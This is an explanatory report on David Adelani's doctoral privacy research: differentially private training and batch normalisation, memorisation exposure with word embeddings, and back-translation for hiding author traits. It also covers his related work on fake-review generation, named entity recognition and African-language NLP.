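On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, the second version reports 77.4% accuracy after pre-training on CIFAR-100, compared with 67.0% for Abadi and colleagues. They also pre-trained on CIFAR-100 but used a different network, so the ten-point gain cannot be credited to normalisation alone.

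The experiment closest to COMPRISE's work on language used AG News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic. At ε = 0.1, layer normalisation raised accuracy from 37.49% to 50.09%. The benefit again depended on the privacy level. In the first version's table, layer normalisation made almost no difference at ε = 0.05, where both networks scored below 32%, and slightly lowered accuracy at ε = 7.

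### Does batch normalisation cost privacy?

According to the abstract of the second version, batch normalisation can be used "without incurring an additional privacy loss". The public images remove the need to release statistics from training, but during training the mean and variance still depend on the private examples in the batch as well as the public ones. Removing one private example changes these statistics, and with them the gradients of all the other examples.

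Clipping limits each gradient's length to C, but a clipped gradient can still change by as much as 2C if it reverses direction. For a batch of L private examples, clipping alone therefore guarantees only that the sum of the gradients changes by no more than (2L − 1)C. With 600 examples, this limit is 1,199C, but DP-SGD adds only enough noise for a change of C.

The real change is probably much smaller, because one image has little effect on an average over hundreds, and the public images dilute it further. A smaller limit would still need a proof, and without one the stated ε does not hold. Van Dijk and Nguyen note that, in general, the gradients in a batch must not influence each other, since such influence increases the distance between the two possible sums.

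The same issue came up in *Why BatchNorm layer is not compatible with DP-SGD*, a PyTorch forum discussion of the paper. One participant argued that the sensitivity limit still holds because clipping happens after normalisation. Another replied that each gradient does stay within the clipping bound C, but sensitivity depends on the sum of all the gradients, and removing one example also changes what the others contribute.

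*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a widely used guide by Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues at Google, states that Davody and colleagues calculate the mean and variance on the public data. That method would be safer than the algorithm in the first version of Davody and colleagues' paper, which joins the public images to the private batch and computes the statistics over both. If the statistics came from public data alone, no private example could affect another's gradient, and the limit of C would hold without further adjustment. Li and colleagues do use public data separately, estimating the curvature of the loss from 500 public images, and their privacy accounting stays the same as for DP-SGD.

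Another solution is to add noise to the statistics and account for the resulting privacy loss. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)* (2020) does this once for the whole dataset, clipping each example's contribution to the means and variances before adding noise.

Layer normalisation needs neither remedy because it never combines examples, so the AG News result does not have this problem. The MNIST result of 88.15%, however, has no proven ε.

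### Private training in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now generally avoid batch normalisation in private training, and Opacus, a PyTorch library for DP-SGD, does not allow it. The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) finds that group normalisation is the most common choice among studies that report their normalisation method, though there is no universal best practice. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) and *Closed-Form Noise Calibration Against Membership Inference for Random-Allocation DP-SGD* (2026) both use group normalisation with 16 groups in their CIFAR-10 experiments. For networks trained on genetic data, *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) replaces batch normalisation with layer normalisation when training is private.

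Batch normalisation may also increase the privacy risk in ordinary training. In *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026), Doan, Gu and Alouani found that networks with batch normalisation memorised unusual examples more strongly than networks without normalisation. Attacks to determine whether an image was in the training data also scored about 3 to 5 percentage points higher on the paper's main measure.

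Later evidence supports the broader idea that normalisation helps private training. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues tested a small network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2025). Accuracy rose from 55.2% without normalisation to about 66% with group normalisation, and to 68.3% with noisy statistics from the whole dataset. The gains were usually smaller with large pre-trained networks, and normalisation sometimes lowered the score on chest X-rays.

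Without public data, private training still loses a lot of accuracy. Even at ε = 8, the best DP-SGD result for CIFAR-10 in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* is 81.4%. Faster learning can help because taking fewer steps allows less noise per step. The curvature method of Li and colleagues matched DP-SGD's peak accuracy at ε = 1 with 42.8% as many steps.

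Pre-training on public data makes a much larger difference. Mokhtari and colleagues report 94.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 for a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. They also tested the approach on retinal photographs, which look very different from ImageNet's images. On a measure where guessing scores 50%, the pre-trained network scored 80.8% at ε = 8, compared with 83.6% without privacy. A network of the same type trained from scratch scored only 57.7%.

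## How does the privacy work relate to Adelani's other research?

Adelani's privacy research, which COMPRISE funded, ran alongside work on African languages. Adelani joined Saarland's language-processing group with little experience in the field, and thanks Klakow in the dissertation's acknowledgements for that chance and for the encouragement to write about African languages.

### The dissertation

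People in Africa speak more than 2,000 languages, some with tens of millions of speakers, but most language software doesn't support them. In *Natural Language Processing for African Languages*, Adelani deals with the shortage of both labelled examples for specific tasks and ordinary text for training general-purpose models.

Much of the work went into creating data with native speakers from Masakhane, a grassroots community of researchers on African languages. Together they built the MasakhaNER datasets for named entity recognition, first for 10 languages and then for 21, and a collection of translated news in 21 languages. These datasets are small because human annotation is expensive, and the translation data has only about 2,000 to 5,000 sentence pairs per language. To make better use of the limited data, Adelani started from models that others had trained on many languages. AfroXLMR,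 for example, is one such model that Adelani and colleagues adapted to 17 African languages.

Adelani lists six other papers from the doctoral years separately as "not related to NLP for African languages". Four are about privacy: the Interspeech paper, the paper on private training, a study of memorisation and a study of back-translation. The other two are about fake reviews and about recognising names from few examples.

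The private training paper appears in that list as "Under Submission", and there is no sign that a journal or conference later published it. In April 2024, Ali Davody's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, still listed only the preprint, under its original title, *Robust Differentially Private Training of Deep Neural Networks*. The publication list in Adelani's 2024 CV omits the paper.

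### How much a network memorises

Developers often build a network on word embeddings that others have already trained. In *Investigating the Impact of Pre-trained Word Embeddings on Memorization in Neural Networks*, Thomas, Adelani and colleagues (2020) tested whether this makes the network more likely to memorise secrets in its own training data. They took 2,000 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and added an invented secret, either a person's illness ("john is suffering from alzheimers") or a four-digit PIN. They then trained a small model on this data to predict the next word.

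After training, they ranked every candidate for the secret by how likely the model found it. They then calculated the secret's "exposure":

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

If the true PIN ranks first among 10,000 candidates, its exposure is 13.3, the highest possible. If it ranks second, the exposure is 12.3. A model that has learned nothing about the secret ranks it at random, which gives an average exposure of about 1.4.

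The table shows the results for illnesses after 40 passes through the data, with ordinary training and with DP-SGD at ε = 10. For the last two columns, the researchers added 16 more secrets of the same kind about other people.

| Embedding (numbers per word) | One secret, ordinary | One secret, DP-SGD | Several secrets, ordinary | Several secrets, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe (100) | 5.87 | 1.61 | 7.90 | 1.72 |
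| GloVe (300) | 6.03 | 1.17 | 13.65 | 2.19 |
| ELMo (1,024) | 13.39 | 2.04 | 9.33 | 0.65 |
| BERT (768) | 14.85 | 0.12 | 14.85 | 1.62 |
| BERT (1,024) | 14.85 | 0.27 | 14.85 | 2.20 |

With DP-SGD, the ten exposure scores average 1.36, about what chance would give. This is much better than the formal guarantee, since ε = 10 allows an output to be about 22,000 times as likely with the secret in the data as without it. However, Thomas and colleagues do not report how well the private models predicted ordinary text, and a model that had learned very little would also have low exposure. Private training was also slow, taking 14 hours with GloVe instead of 12 minutes.

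The comparison between embeddings is harder to trust. The paper gives a vocabulary of 12,921 words, which limits exposure to 13.66, so the BERT scores of 14.85 must come from a longer list of candidates. According to the text, GloVe also reaches its maximum at the 12th pass through the data, but the table shows scores of around 6 after 40 passes with one secret. The researchers report more cautiously that longer vectors led to equal or higher exposure for GloVe and BERT.

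The study does not show whether embeddings leak the text they were trained on. Thomas and colleagues left that question for later work.

### Hiding an author's gender or race

Even when a text contains no names, its wording can reveal the writer's gender or ethnicity. In *Preventing Author Profiling through Zero-Shot Multilingual Back-Translation*, Adelani, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to hide these traits by translating English text into another language and back. One of their examples is "thank u papi", where "papi" suggests a Latino speaker. Translating the sentence through French keeps "papi", but translating it through Chinese produces "Thank you dad".

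Adelani had earlier worked on predicting such traits. The 2024 CV includes a 2019 paper on demographic inference from multilingual social media data.

Back-translation needs no examples labelled by gender or race, because it uses ordinary translation software. Adelani and colleagues tested six intermediate languages on three datasets. They measured privacy by how well a BERT classifier could still predict the author's trait, and utility by how well another classifier could identify sentiment or, for VerbMobil, the function of an utterance. These are the F1-scores before and after translation through Chinese:

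| Dataset | Trait | Predicting the trait | Useful task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL | Race | 88.79 → 66.65 | 75.13 → 71.68 |
| VerbMobil | Gender | 72.24 → 63.96 | 59.73 → 51.70 |
| Yelp | Gender | 87.92 → 72.85 | 97.55 → 92.22 |

On DIAL, the attacker's score fell by 22 points and the useful task's score by fewer than four. On VerbMobil, the phone conversations that the Interspeech paper also used, both scores fell by about eight points, a less encouraging result. The choice of language also matters. On DIAL, German kept more of the original wording and slightly more utility than Chinese, but the attacker still scored 81.37.

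Adelani and colleagues compared back-translation with five style-transfer methods, which rewrite text from one group's style into another's. These methods reduced the attacker's score on DIAL much further than back-translation did, in one case to 13.99, but damaged the text more. A score that low can also be misleading when there are only two groups, because an attacker who knows about the rewriting can reverse the answers of a classifier that is nearly always wrong.

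Human raters preferred back-translation. Three volunteers from the lab, some of whom had co-written the paper, rated 100 Yelp sentences per method. On a five-point scale for preserving content, back-translation through Chinese scored 4.19, and the better of two style transfer methods scored 3.42. In one example, a style transfer method turned a complaint about a "very poorly run" hotel into praise for how clean it was.

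The paper's overall ranking averages each method's scores for privacy, utility, content and fluency. Chinese back-translation has the highest average of any method on DIAL, at 53.40. But the unaltered text scores 58.69, partly because it gets full marks for preserving its own content. The average therefore does little to show whether the extra privacy justifies the loss in the other scores.

All these results are for an attacker who trained a classifier on unaltered text. An attacker who knew about the method could run labelled examples through the same translation software and train on the output, which would probably recover some of the lost accuracy. Adelani and colleagues did not test this. Back-translation also has no differential privacy guarantee, since nothing limits how strongly the output can depend on the original sentence.

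The researchers acknowledge two other weaknesses. Translation leaves explicit clues in place, such as the mention of a husband in "me and my husband". Translation software also sometimes adds content that wasn't in the original.

### Reusing pre-trained models

Adelani's back-translation work is one of several projects in which he adapted or reused a model that others had trained. An earlier project, on deception, came from a 2019 internship at Japan's National Institute of Informatics. In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned GPT-2, an early text generator from OpenAI, on Amazon and Yelp reviews. They gave it real reviews as starting points and used BERT to discard any output with the wrong sentiment. When 80 volunteers tried to pick the real review from a set of four, they chose more or less at random.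 Detection software did better but was still far from reliable.

*TOKEN is a MASK* (Davody, Adelani and colleagues, 2022), a paper on named entity recognition, is closer to the privacy work. It uses a language model's general knowledge to make up for missing training data. To classify "Munich" in a sentence, the method adds "Munich is a" followed by a blank for the model to fill. BERT's top prediction is "city", which is on a list of words for places, so the method labels Munich as a location.

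They tested the method on i2b2, a medical dataset often used for de-identification. With 100 samples, it raised the F1-score of a standard approach from 62.3 to 65.1, compared with 94.8 for a model trained on all the data. A score of 65 means the model misses many details, raises many false alarms, or both, so it would not be good enough to de-identify patient records.

In the dissertation, Adelani cites this paper as an example of transferring knowledge between kinds of text, and uses related techniques to transfer it between languages. For Hausa and Yorùbá, Adelani had only a few labelled sentences, so the researchers labelled more sentences automatically, using lists of names from Wikidata and rules for recognising dates. They then used methods that reduce the harm from wrong labels. For translation, fine-tuning a large existing model on a small amount of good data worked best.

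The two lines of work share tasks and techniques, but this doesn't mean one led to the other. Adelani presented the work on Hausa and Yorùbá in 2020, the same year as the Interspeech paper.

### What de-identification would need in African languages

The privacy papers that alter text test their methods only on English. In any language, this kind of de-identification requires named entity recognition, because software must find the names in a conversation, whether in Yorùbá or English, before it can replace them. The MasakhaNER datasets could therefore be useful for privacy, though this is inferred from how the replacement method works. Adelani presents the datasets as a response to the neglect of African languages in research.

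MasakhaNER consists of news, while COMPRISE wanted to protect private conversations. This difference matters because models tested on YoNER, a newer dataset on Mila's page about Adelani, performed substantially worse when they moved between kinds of text, especially to blogs and films. YoNER contains about 5,000 Yorùbá sentences from the Bible, blogs, films, radio and Wikipedia. It labels only people, organisations and places, while the Interspeech paper also treats dates and times as private.

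General tools for finding personal information do not yet fill this gap. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's detection model, notes that most research on the problem focuses on English. OpenAI's own documentation (2026) acknowledges that the model still performs worse in some cases because of a language's script or conventions. Test data is also scarce. For *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-lingual Privacy Leakage via Language-specific and Universal Privacy Neurons* (2025), researchers had to build their own multilingual dataset of personal information, and none of its six languages is African.

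Back-translation has a similar limitation. Adelani and colleagues chose six intermediate languages with plenty of data so that the translations would be decent. For a text in Yorùbá, the software would also need to translate well to and from Yorùbá. The dissertation's translation datasets could help with that, though Adelani and colleagues did not try it.

### Adelani's research since the doctorate

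Privacy was still one of Adelani's stated interests near the end of the doctorate. Underline's speaker profile from the final year, *David Adelani*, lists "privacy in NLP" alongside African languages and multilingual models. The 2024 CV still lists "Privacy-preserving machine learning", last among four interests.

By early 2026, Adelani's CV no longer listed privacy among his research interests. It listed multilingual language processing, languages with few digital resources, and the adaptation of large language models. Mila's page does not mention privacy either. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community*, which covers a fellowship he received in 2025, describes research on text and speech in under-resourced languages. The grant is worth $499,400 over three years, for work on models that handle many languages, cultures and kinds of media.

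Judging by the titles in the two CVs, the 2021 back-translation study was Adelani's last paper mainly about privacy. Recent projects include AfrIFact, a fact-checking dataset in ten African languages and English, and Afri-MCQA, which tests models' cultural knowledge in 15 African languages through text and speech.
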